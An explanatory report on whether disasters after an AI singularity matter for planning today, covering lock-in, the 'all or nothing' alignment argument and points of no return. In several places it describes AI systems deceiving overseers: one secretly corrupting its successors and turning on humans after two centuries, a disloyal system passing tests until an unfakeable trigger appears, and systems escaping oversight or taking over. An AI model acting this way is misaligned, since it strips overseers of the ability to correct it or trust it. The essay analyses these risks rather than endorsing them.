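# Human influence after an AI singularity, and whether later failures matter for planning now

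## What do "singularity", "human influence" and "failure" mean here?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people who expect it also expect a technological singularity, a period in which AI makes technology and economic output grow far faster than ever before. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to arrive during that period. This raises the question of whether people who care about the long-term future should spend any effort today on disasters that could happen only once superintelligence exists, perhaps centuries later.

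A common argument against planning now for failures after a singularity relies on loosely defined terms. The argument is that if the singularity goes badly, nothing will remain to protect, and if it goes well, minds far more capable than any human will handle whatever comes next. Leaving a problem to such successors is called deferral, and it may be sensible for many problems. But the loose terms hide disagreements about how much humans could still change after a singularity, and about whether a disaster that strikes late also began late.

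### Three senses of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and complained that writers often mix several of them together. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the word much. Its three most important meanings are an intelligence explosion, a limit to prediction, and accelerating growth. The *Singularity* reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with much the same division.

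The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument works only if this loop repeats, with each system better than its predecessor at AI research in particular. The gains could also dwindle after a few rounds.

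Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The claim before the proviso is nearly the whole case for deferral. Sandberg's survey quotes that claim but omits the proviso.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge emphasized how little humans could foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he argued that events past that point are as unimaginable to humans as opera is to a flatworm, so long-term thinking becomes impractical almost by definition.

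That usage seems to settle the practical question too quickly, before anyone has looked at a single disaster. Nobody today can guess what a superintelligence will think about, but some facts still constrain it. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, which caps any growth that depends on physical resources. Vinge did not assume total ignorance either. In the 1993 essay, he says that humans are free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but admits that the right push may be unclear. Someone with no idea what lies past the singularity would have no reason to prefer one push to another.

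Economists look instead at economic output. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, contrasted the idea of runaway growth with a tradition, going back to Malthus, that expects growth to stall. In some economic models, output passes every finite level by a fixed date. In a recent example, from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), stocks of data and capital each yield only finite growth alone, but each helps the other grow, and together they send output to infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field does. Something outside the model has to change the path of output before that date, but the model may still describe much of the growth leading up to it.

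Here "singularity" means a period of AI-driven growth far faster than any before it. The term doesn't imply that growth becomes infinite or that nobody can foresee what follows. Good's loop would be one cause of such a period. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not justified their assumption that machine intelligence will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, since good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad treats the economic claims separately, as weaker claims that are contentious but deserve serious consideration. Under the growth definition, a reader who agrees with Thorstad about intelligence can still ask what humans could change after a period of very fast growth.

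Superintelligence may arrive near the start of the spurt rather than at its end. The spurt might end at technological maturity, when nearly everything that can be invented has been. Sandberg sketches how a society might get there, assuming that the number of useful facts to discover is finite. Discovery speeds up while each finding helps with the next, then slows as fewer facts remain, and knowledge levels off just below its limit. Other things of value could keep growing after that. So "after superintelligence", "after the singularity" and "at technological maturity" could refer to times centuries apart.

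### Aligned with whom?

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its makers or overseers intend. Anyone who calls a system aligned therefore has to specify whose intentions they mean. A system could be aligned with a health ministry, or with one ambitious general who might use it against other generals.

Alignment alone therefore doesn't make an outcome good. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop, rather than loss of control over the systems. On this view, a singularity with perfectly obedient machines could still end in catastrophe. A defender of deferral can answer that a superintelligence aligned with sensible overseers would warn them in time. It might, but the outcome would then depend heavily on who the overseers are and whether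 their decisions still change anything.

### A test for human influence

Human influence is the degree to which the outcome would differ if humans chose differently. Political theorists have defined power similarly. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert ties an agent's power over an outcome to how far the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Brian Barry, whose account Lukes and Haglund examine in *Power and Luck* (2005), split success into luck, which is the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness, which is how much trying raises that probability.

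Suppose a parliament has adopted every proposal of its AI adviser for twenty years, and its members get the laws they want 95 per cent of the time. Neither the voting record nor that figure shows how much the members' instructions and scrutiny contribute. Without them, members might get what they want only 15 per cent of the time, in which case their efforts add 80 points. Or they might get it 94 per cent of the time anyway, because the adviser's goals happen to be much like theirs, and their efforts would add only one point.

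The two parliaments differ when the members and the adviser want different things. If the decisive parliament rejects a bill, the rejection holds. If the lucky parliament does so, the ministries, which run on the adviser's software, carry on as before. Barry therefore measures power by how much opposition an actor could overcome, even if none appears. The political scientist Keith Dowding makes a related point about groups that get what they want from society without effort. If they are lucky but not powerful, they cannot respond when someone challenges their interests.

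Lukes and Haglund object that Dowding's distinction misses power that works without anyone deliberately using it. Capitalists constrain politicians by going about their normal business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on what capitalists do. The adviser might be constrained in the same way. It may have dropped a hundred bills over the years because it expected the members to refuse them, in which case two decades without a single "no" would not be evidence that the members are powerless. The test should therefore cover both whether a veto would hold and how the proposals would change if the members' wishes changed.

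Influence can also fall well short of control. Suppose the veto does hold, but each bill runs to 40,000 pages and no member can tell a good one from a bad one. The members have influence, because a "no" would change the law, but they can't use it to pursue any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements for effective intervention: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. It also notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards.

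*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level, so a parliament might lose control of the wording of tax law and still decide how much tax the rich pay. The paper also separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to shape the world, because it isn't always clear how the first would lead to the second. In this report, "loss of control" has the narrower meaning that humans can no longer direct or correct the systems that decide what happens.

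### Out of human hands, or out of human control?

People say that the future will one day no longer be up to humans, and they can mean either of two things.

A future is out of human hands when human mistakes no longer matter. If members of the parliament misread a forecast or draft a clause badly, the adviser catches the mistake. The members still decide what the laws are for, and the laws would change if they wanted something else. A future is out of human control when humans can no longer choose what happens. In that case, the laws would stay the same even if every member wanted to change them.

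If humans lose control, the future is also out of human hands, because human mistakes can't matter when no human choice does. But the future can be out of human hands without humans having lost control. Much of the hope people place in aligned AI is for a future like this, in which humans set the aims and machines supply the competence.

That hope works for mistakes about means, but people also make mistakes about ends. A parliament might sincerely want something cruel, or something it would regret after ten more years of thought. If the adviser overrides the wish, the members lose some control, and if it complies, a human mistake still matters, possibly a great deal. It would help if the adviser argued with them first, but if it always wins the argument, it is again unclear who is choosing.

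Both conditions differ from lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Humans could lose all influence without lock-in if AI systems kept changing course among themselves long afterwards.

### When does a failure begin?

A failure here is an event or process that leaves the long-run future far worse than it could have been. Every failure has two dates, one for its cause and one for when the damage arrives. The damage is usually easy to date. The cause is harder, because causes stretch back indefinitely, and under a loose enough definition someone in 2026 helps cause everything that follows. The influence test suggests dating the cause to the last choice, by humans or by AI systems, that could still have averted the failure. If the singularity itself counts as "before", the two dates divide failures into three kinds.

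- In an early failure, the last chance and the damage both come before. A small group uses AI to design a pathogen, say, and it kills most of humanity while superintelligence is still a research project.
- In a delayed failure, the last chance passes before and the damage comes after. Ord supplies the ingredients for one: when AI systems build their own successors, a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. The corrupted line might serve people well for two hundred years, until it no longer needed them.
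- In a late failure, the last chance and the damage both come after. Two settlements around different stars, each with sound institutions and loyal AI advisers, quarrel over a boundary and fight a war that ruins both. They could have settled the matter up to the final week.

People easily mistake delayed failures for late ones because they date a disaster by when the damage happens. For example, the parliament described earlier might permanently hand all its powers to the adviser in its two-hundredth year, with terrible results. This would be a late failure if the members understood the step and could have refused, but misjudged it. It would be a delayed failure if careless training before the singularity had given the adviser a hidden aim, and by the two-hundredth year every court and army relied on its copies, so that refusing would have changed nothing. In that case, the people who could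 have prevented the failure were those who trained the adviser.

Some processes are hard to sort because it is unclear when the last chance to reverse them would pass. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a loss of human influence with no hidden aim and no sudden jump in capability, in which AI displaces people step by step from the economy, culture and the state. Those systems have always depended on human participation, which gave people some influence over them and made them liable to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. Once the systems no longer depend on people, that limit disappears. The last chance to reverse the process might pass within a decade of the first steps, or it might remain for a century because people could still take the work back, with some sacrifice. The failure would be delayed in the first case and late in the second, and people living through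 the early years could not be sure which it would be.

The rule also slightly favours deferral, because it counts a failure as late whenever later people could still avert it, however much harder that would be by then. The two settlements might be able to agree on a boundary even with their fleets facing each other. But their ancestors could more easily have agreed on a rule for drawing boundaries before either settlement existed, when nobody knew which side the rule would favour.

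## Why think that every decisive choice comes before the singularity?

Many people who expect superintelligence also think it is the last thing humans will have to get right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, names this the "all or nothing" view, because on this view the whole long-term future depends on whether alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, but they state the case for it fairly. Written out in steps, with an unstated assumption added at the start, the argument is:

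1. Whatever superintelligence aims at will largely determine what happens after it arrives.
2. Superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned.
3. If it is misaligned, it takes control for good, and nothing that people prepared for later problems makes any difference.
4. If it is aligned, it handles later problems better than anyone alive today could, and earlier preparations are redundant.
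5. So, among the things people can do now about the long-term future, only work on alignment matters much.

The argument can hold even if preparing for later problems has some value. Suppose alignment has an even chance of succeeding, and count a misaligned future as worth nothing and an aligned one as worth 100. Work that raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent is then worth one point. Preparation for a later problem helps only in the half of cases where alignment succeeds, so to be worth as much it would have to raise the value of an aligned future from 100 to 102. If an aligned superintelligence would have solved the problem anyway, no preparation could add that much. But if aligned futures range from 20 to 100 for reasons unrelated to alignment, a two-point improvement might not be hard to achieve. Most of the dispute is about how much aligned futures differ from one another,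 and whether anyone today can affect the difference.

In some fields the argument is clearly right. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than chemists can, the candidates chemists find by hand today will matter only until then.

### What the best-known defenders wrote

Good made a version of the either-or argument several years before writing the line about the "last invention". In a 1959 report that Stafforini quotes, Good predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

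Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected the machines to give political and economic advice, partly to make up for problems they would cause, such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease. Good also wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. Good treated the route to this lightly, suggesting that the American and Russian machines would hold a summit, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. Still, anyone who shares Good's worry about conflict has to care about how many machines there are and who controls them, as well as what goals they have.

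The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for deferral more explicitly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that if reasoning can answer questions of ethics and policy, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than humans, who could therefore delegate many of their decisions to it. He expected it to be able to help with almost any problem. The paper also gives a reason to expect a superintelligence that starts with good goals to keep them. An agent will not willingly change what it wants, because the change would make the thing it wants now less likely.

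Bostrom limited that last argument to systems with an explicit and clearly identified top goal, and the same paper contains two warnings that are hard to reconcile with the slogan. The builders might make a superintelligence that serves only themselves. Or the superintelligence might create a "false utopia", which people today would judge desirable but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

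When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him as saying that, whether humanity succeeds or fails, superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". But the book also has a chapter on worlds where several superintelligences coexist, according to a reader's summary from 2020. In such a world, a second technological leap could later give one of them a decisive advantage over the rest, or a treaty could unite them. Either event would be decisive and could come long after the first superintelligence.

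In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) defended the focus on superintelligence by arguing that more powerful minds have bigger effects, so most of the value at stake lies with the most powerful ones. He added that this doesn't imply superintelligence will come soon. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critical essay, Yudkowsky proposed building a self-improving "Friendly AI" that would in effect take over the world, first of all to stop anyone else's unfriendly AI from doing so. The essay calls such a system a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the world's top-level decisions. Under that plan, premise 1 would be true by design.

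Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares has given a probability for something close to premise 4. In 2022 he put the chance of a "strong utopia", a future that realises at least 95 per cent of its potential value, at roughly 100 per cent if humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. That condition is very demanding, because a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still fall far short of it. Soares also thinks an aligned system might well set some guardrails and then hand many choices about the future back to humans. Humans would then still be making important choices long after superintelligence arrived.

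### The last era of human mistakes

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any single system takes over.

If thousands of lives depended on a chess game, it would be irresponsible to rely on a good human player, however careful, because computers play better and more reliably than any human. It would be more sensible to consult a computer, perhaps with some strong players on hand to catch its occasional errors, much as airlines keep pilots. Computers are still worse than people at most important decisions, but Cotton-Barratt regards this as a temporary limitation of the technology. Good enough AI systems could catch serious human errors in any field where people wanted them to.

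Cotton-Barratt then argues that nearly everyone would come to use AI advisers. Actors who refused their advice would gradually lose power to those who took it, even if the advantage in any one year were small. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 1 per cent a year faster because of its adviser, it will be about seven times as large as the other after 200 years. Public institutions might have no direct rivals, but people would eventually think it deeply irresponsible for them to make important decisions without consulting AI.

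Humans could still make the decisions in this world, with advice. They might decide some matters largely on their own, such as whom to marry or what is ultimately worth valuing. Cotton-Barratt admits that such a world "might still collapse" if it met too difficult a challenge, but it would not collapse through foolish errors. He sees no prospect of helping the people who will live in it, and focuses instead on the period just before, which he calls the last era of human mistakes.

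Cotton-Barratt imagines that AI during that period is cheap and close to human level in many fields. It is already better than humans where feedback is quick and clear, as in parts of scientific research and some ways of gaining power, but still worse than the best humans in unprecedented situations, where there is little feedback to learn from. The approach of superintelligence is one of those situations, so people would get the least reliable help with some of their most important decisions.

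If nobody makes serious mistakes after the singularity, the outcome depends on the conditions people set up beforehand. Cotton-Barratt gives most weight to who the actors are, including the AI systems and institutions that people create, and to how much power each has and what kind. He suggests that the social equilibrium, such as whether certain actions are prohibited, and the available technologies may also matter.

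This argument is better than the either-or one because the starting conditions for the singularity include much more than whether AI is aligned. For example, they would still be bad if a vindictive person controlled an aligned system.

  

Under competition, though, actors lose power only for mistakes about how to win. A state that ignores its advisers' military forecasts may lose a province, but it may lose nothing by ignoring their advice on how to treat a minority. Cotton-Barratt has a related suspicion, which he calls vague, that AI will give good advice about gaining power before it gives good advice about values, because it is easier to tell whether a bid for power has worked. And if one government or one AI system runs the world, it has no competitors, so it can ignore good advice indefinitely without losing power to anyone. So a defender of the all-or-nothing view can't assume that,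 in the same future, a single system settles everything and rivalry makes everyone listen to good advice.

### Why deliberate steering might last

Something nobody planned for could later ruin even a good starting position. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas gave a reason to think that such surprises might end.

They ask which forces best explain what happens in the world at a given time. Ten billion years ago the answer was physics, ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was increasingly culture. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Early culture mostly lacked foresight too. People made cheese, for example, long before they knew about bacteria. Modern humans can put people on the Moon and eradicate smallpox, but a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for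 their great-great-grandchildren. Humans still understand and care too little about the long-run effects of their actions, and coordinate too badly, to choose among those effects.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define deliberate steering as effort to advance large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. The Choice Transition is the process by which such steering becomes the dominant influence on history. AI could speed up this process by improving foresight and coordination, or by concentrating power.

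Steering might last because those doing it could notice a force that was about to overtake them and act first, which evolution could not do with culture. For example, if a coalition of governments noticed a new kind of self-copying company on course to outgrow every state, it could ban the company or admit it on strict terms before it had much influence. A force that can do this every time has no obvious way to lose its place, except through an outside shock such as an alien invasion, or a decision to give up control, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think unlikely. They think a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could qualify as such a force, so it needn't belong to a single ruler.

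If this is right, there may well be a last period in which unplanned events decide who shapes the future, but it need not end with the singularity. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas themselves describe how AI could delay the transition. Highly optimised AI businesses might compete so fiercely that nobody could pursue anything but efficiency and growth. They guess that the people or institutions behind those businesses would eventually strike a deal, though perhaps not if too many of the systems had escaped oversight. If the deal took three centuries, the choice of who shapes the future would come three centuries after superintelligence.

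Whoever steers the future also keeps making choices after the transition. A democracy that fully controlled its future in the year 3000 could still vote for something terrible in 3001. The earlier period is decisive only if the values and institutions of those who steer first largely fix what later ones will choose, perhaps because AI systems enforce the founding rules.

### The point of no return

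The last useful choice might also come well before the singularity. In *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk of AI takeover can no longer reduce it much. That could happen years before any AI holds political power. When planning a career, someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years therefore can't assume that a six-year degree would leave nine years for useful work.

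Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody can align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The AI might take several more years to conquer the world, but it would already be too late to prevent that. In the second, many weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it still makes politics so tribal that no government or AI project would take the risk seriously.

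One commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. Suppose only a net can stop a falling ball. If the net works at speeds up to 19.6 metres per second, the point of no return comes two seconds after the drop. A net that works at twice that speed moves it to four seconds. It would therefore make no sense to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. The commenter added that influence over AI has been declining for a very long time. Some was lost when OpenAI launched, some when Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks didn't discover natural selection. Another commenter noted that, if any physically possible action counts, there is hardly a point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type the source code of a friendly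 AI.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed, and replied that the original post had already tied the point of no return to a "we", a group that had some influence and could lose it. Kokotajlo also meant the loss to be relative to the group's current influence, so if nine-tenths of its earlier influence disappeared before 2020, the point of no return is when most of the remaining tenth goes. The post had also allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago.

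That reply settles whose influence counts and what to measure it against, but not which interventions to include. The date can still move if the group later finds a stronger intervention, such as a much better way to detect hidden aims in AI systems. Another commenter pointed out that people have less influence over the outcome as they learn more about it. The career advice still holds, because a plan that produces results only after its last useful date is a bad plan, even if that date is imprecise.

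Kokotajlo's argument gives much weaker support to the claim that every decisive choice comes early. Its "we" refers to a community of people worried about AI risk. That community could lose its influence in 2030, and a parliament could still make a decisive choice in 2200.

### Which gaps can the view close?

The easiest objection to answer is the one to premise 4, that aligned superintelligence will handle later problems. Cotton-Barratt admits that a competent civilisation might still collapse, but a problem too hard for a superintelligence is almost certainly too hard for anyone working today, so it gives nobody a reason to start now. The exceptions are problems that are easier to prevent early than to solve late, which is one of several conditions under which deferral fails.

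A harder question is whom the superintelligence is aligned with. Premise 4 needs an AI that pursues something good for everyone, but premise 2, which looks undeniable, would count a system as aligned even if it were aligned with one ambitious general. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a superintelligence could be aligned without pursuing the good of everyone. During an intelligence explosion, a small group could use AI of middling ability to take over a country. The group would then also control the later, more powerful superintelligence, so nobody could ask it to restore the balance of power.

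A defender could redefine "aligned" to mean aligned with what humanity as a whole would ideally want, which is close to the condition Soares set. This makes premise 4 far more plausible. But under this definition, a perfectly obedient AI that serves a dictator is misaligned, and preventing dictatorship is part of "alignment work". The conclusion that only alignment matters then holds only because "alignment" includes politics.

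Or the defender could argue that it doesn't matter much who is in charge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines the idea that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. This would close the gap almost completely, but it is a lot to assume about dictators. Conditions would have to be good enough for them to reach the right view, and they would have to care enough to act on it.

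The most natural way to fix the argument is to accept that the distribution of power also matters and to settle it early as well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests requiring AI systems to refuse requests to help with coups, buying military AI from several providers, and giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers. This approach drops the claim that only alignment matters but keeps the claim that the decisive choices come early. Vinding similarly argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that one can accept that AI will dominate the future without concluding that technical work on the risks of a fast takeoff is the best response.

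Several powerful groups, each with its own loyal superintelligence, could still fight one another, as Good feared. Soares considers the related case of humanity meeting an alien civilisation. He argues that if both sides have reached the limits of technology, neither can easily destroy the other, and both get more of what they want by trading than by fighting a long war. This argument is weaker for rivals on Earth in the early years, when one side might hope to win quickly.

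The hardest case for this view is people who receive good advice and ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They might choose AI advisers the same way, and get flattery from a system that could have told them the truth. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that it would also be difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. Bostrom suggested letting the superintelligence work out what people meant, or what they would think after very long reflection. That would help with a badly worded request, but not with a ruler who hears what he would think after long reflection, dislikes it, and tells the machine to carry on as before.

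## Could the long-term future be fixed soon after the singularity?

Until now, every ruler who ignored good advice has eventually died or lost power, and the next one might have listened. Advanced AI could remove that safeguard by letting a government keep its laws and aims in force for millions of years. Decisions from the first few decades after the singularity could then determine most of what happens afterward.

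How much a lock-in would settle matters for planning. Suppose a world government adopts a constitution in 2080 that nobody can ever change. If the constitution governs everything, no new failure can begin after 2080. People might still suffer terribly in the year 9000, but the last chance to prevent it would have passed by 2080. If the constitution fixes only a few things, such as borders and a ban on certain weapons, people in 9000 could still ruin whatever it leaves open. Planning for failures that begin after a lock-in could therefore be worthwhile only if the lock-in is partial.

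### What counts as lock-in

The most detailed case that lock-in is possible comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-term future "locked in" when the range of likely outcomes for that feature narrows sharply. Human extinction would count. They worry most about global value lock-in, in which the values of powerful actors narrow to a small part of the original range and no powerful actor is likely to adopt any others. It needn't last forever, but it must last for millions of years and greatly affect how good the future is.

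Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because its meaning depends on who is unable to make the change. An army of robots might be able to overthrow a constitution but never do it because its makers built it to dislike the idea.

One drawback of their own definition, which they acknowledge, is that it treats rash and thoughtful decisions alike. Under it, a parliament that has debated slavery for five hundred years and is now almost certain never to bring it back has locked in abolition, even though its members could change the law tomorrow if they wanted to. Lock-in can therefore happen without any loss of human influence.

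MacAskill thinks the word "lock-in" causes confusion. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he instead uses the title's term for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after someone builds aligned superintelligence. The winner's form of government might then change dramatically several times. But if who won still affected the value of the future a million years later, that would be persistent path-dependence, even though no particular law or regime had lasted.

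### How an institution could keep its aims

To pursue a goal for millions of years, an institution would need an exact record of it. Writing is a poor record because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, such as digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had asked the institution's founders what they would want in thousands of difficult cases. The goal could be almost anything, such as making all decisions democratically or revering a particular religion.

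Digital records also decay, but error correction can make the losses negligible. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping each year, and a machine annually corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the majority has about a three-in-a-million chance of being wrong each year, so a given bit would typically survive for a few hundred thousand years. With 25 copies, the chance of losing even one bit out of a quadrillion over a billion years is about five in a billion. Modern codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. A meteor would destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would also have to spread the copies around the world.

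Someone must then act on the record. Human officials also want other things, such as status and survival, but AGI could do all the essential work instead. The AGI would have to be aligned with the institution's founders, whoever they were. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than alignment in general, partly because roughly human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive to build and check. If nobody achieves even this much alignment, they expect misaligned AI to take over, so ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue then either.

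Drift is harder to prevent than data corruption. Error correction keeps stored data the same, but an AI that works in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Its concepts might shift too. For example, an AI whose job is to protect democracy could one day have to decide how many votes to give a person who has made a million copies of himself.

In such a case the institution could run the original AI, unchanged since the founders left it, and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The answer might depend on how the case was described, so the institution could brief many copies in different ways and have them discuss it. For everyday work, it could often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. If a job required long experience, more recently reset copies could supervise the experienced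 ones and block anything catastrophic.

A disloyal system might still pass every test while waiting for a signal the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising any system that receives such an unusual input and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think a determined institution could probably build transparent enough AI, though they are quite unsure how interpretable future systems will be.

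If the copies kept disagreeing about a question, the institution could refuse to consider it. It could even halt all philosophy, or all technological change, so that it never had to judge anything new. That might preserve its values, but a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could be stuck on Earth when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

### Who or what could stop it?

The institution has to survive as well as stay loyal to its own aims. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as a world government. They think that if most of the world's powers agreed to set one up, it could keep that position.

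Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. If a local disaster destroyed some copies of an AI system, the institution could replace them using copies stored elsewhere.

Its own population would pose little threat either. Soldiers, clerks and power-station workers can bring down a government by refusing to work, but not if loyal AI does their jobs. That would leave active rebellion, which the institution could prevent by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably at least matched a human brain's, or nearly $88,000 for a year of constant watching. Historically, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the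 annual cost per person would fall to between about $300 and $15,000 within ten years, in a world that might also be much richer.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere at once. They also point out that a government could make revolution impossible and still let people change its laws by voting.

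Alien civilisations are the main exception, since they might already be more powerful than the institution when they met it. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which that meeting is billions of years away. Otherwise, the institution could last until usable energy ran out, unless an unforeseen event disrupted the whole universe.

They regard their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid. They are less sure that AI could be kept loyal, because although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which it could do by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20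 per cent.

Their most confident claim is therefore about a civilisation willing to give up growth and discovery. An institution that wanted both stability and progress would depend much more on solving drift. They also accept that moral inquiry might lead every institution that pursues it to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to inquire could lock in whatever values they liked.

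### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill accepts this argument and describes other ways values could last, some of which need no world government. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it, provided each could verify what the other had built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a single country might use AI to make an irrevocable threat, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would greatly harm the country itself.

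A ruler might also stay alive indefinitely, since medicine could end ageing or the ruler could become a digital mind. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. There would then be no succession crisis, and his generals would all share his opinions.

Values could also outlast the people who held them. Most new beings after the singularity will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely loved him, and would not need censors or secret police. Well-meaning democracies could also fix their values in this way. If moral progress depends partly on young people disagreeing with their elders, a generation that designs its children to share its moral views may end that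 progress.

People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove his loyalty by making it permanent. They might even add a desire never to undo the edit. An immortal ruler, who might otherwise change his mind after hundreds of years, could use such edits to keep his goals fixed.

MacAskill expects AI to compress the invention of all these technologies into years or decades, so a wide-open future could become mostly settled quite suddenly. He also expects fewer shocks afterwards, because better forecasting would help rulers avoid many mistakes, and at technological maturity there would be no new inventions to upset the balance of power.

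### How ten secure years could become a million

Leaders wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In the process that MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, the leaders of a new world government begin with only enough control to be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If each period is twice as long as the last, their total time in power passes a million years in the seventeenth period and a billion in the twenty-seventh.

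The leaders could lose power in any period, so their chance of lasting depends on how that risk changes over time. Suppose they face a 5 per cent chance of losing power every ten years and never get better at preventing it. Their chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 0.6 per cent. If the first period is ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the risk in each stays at 5 per cent, they have about a 25 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, though they would still almost certainly fall eventually. If they also halve the risk each period, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and so on, they have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

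Forethought gives the general rule in a footnote to MacAskill's essay. If *h(t)* is the risk of losing power per unit of time at time *t*, the chance of surviving until *T* is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

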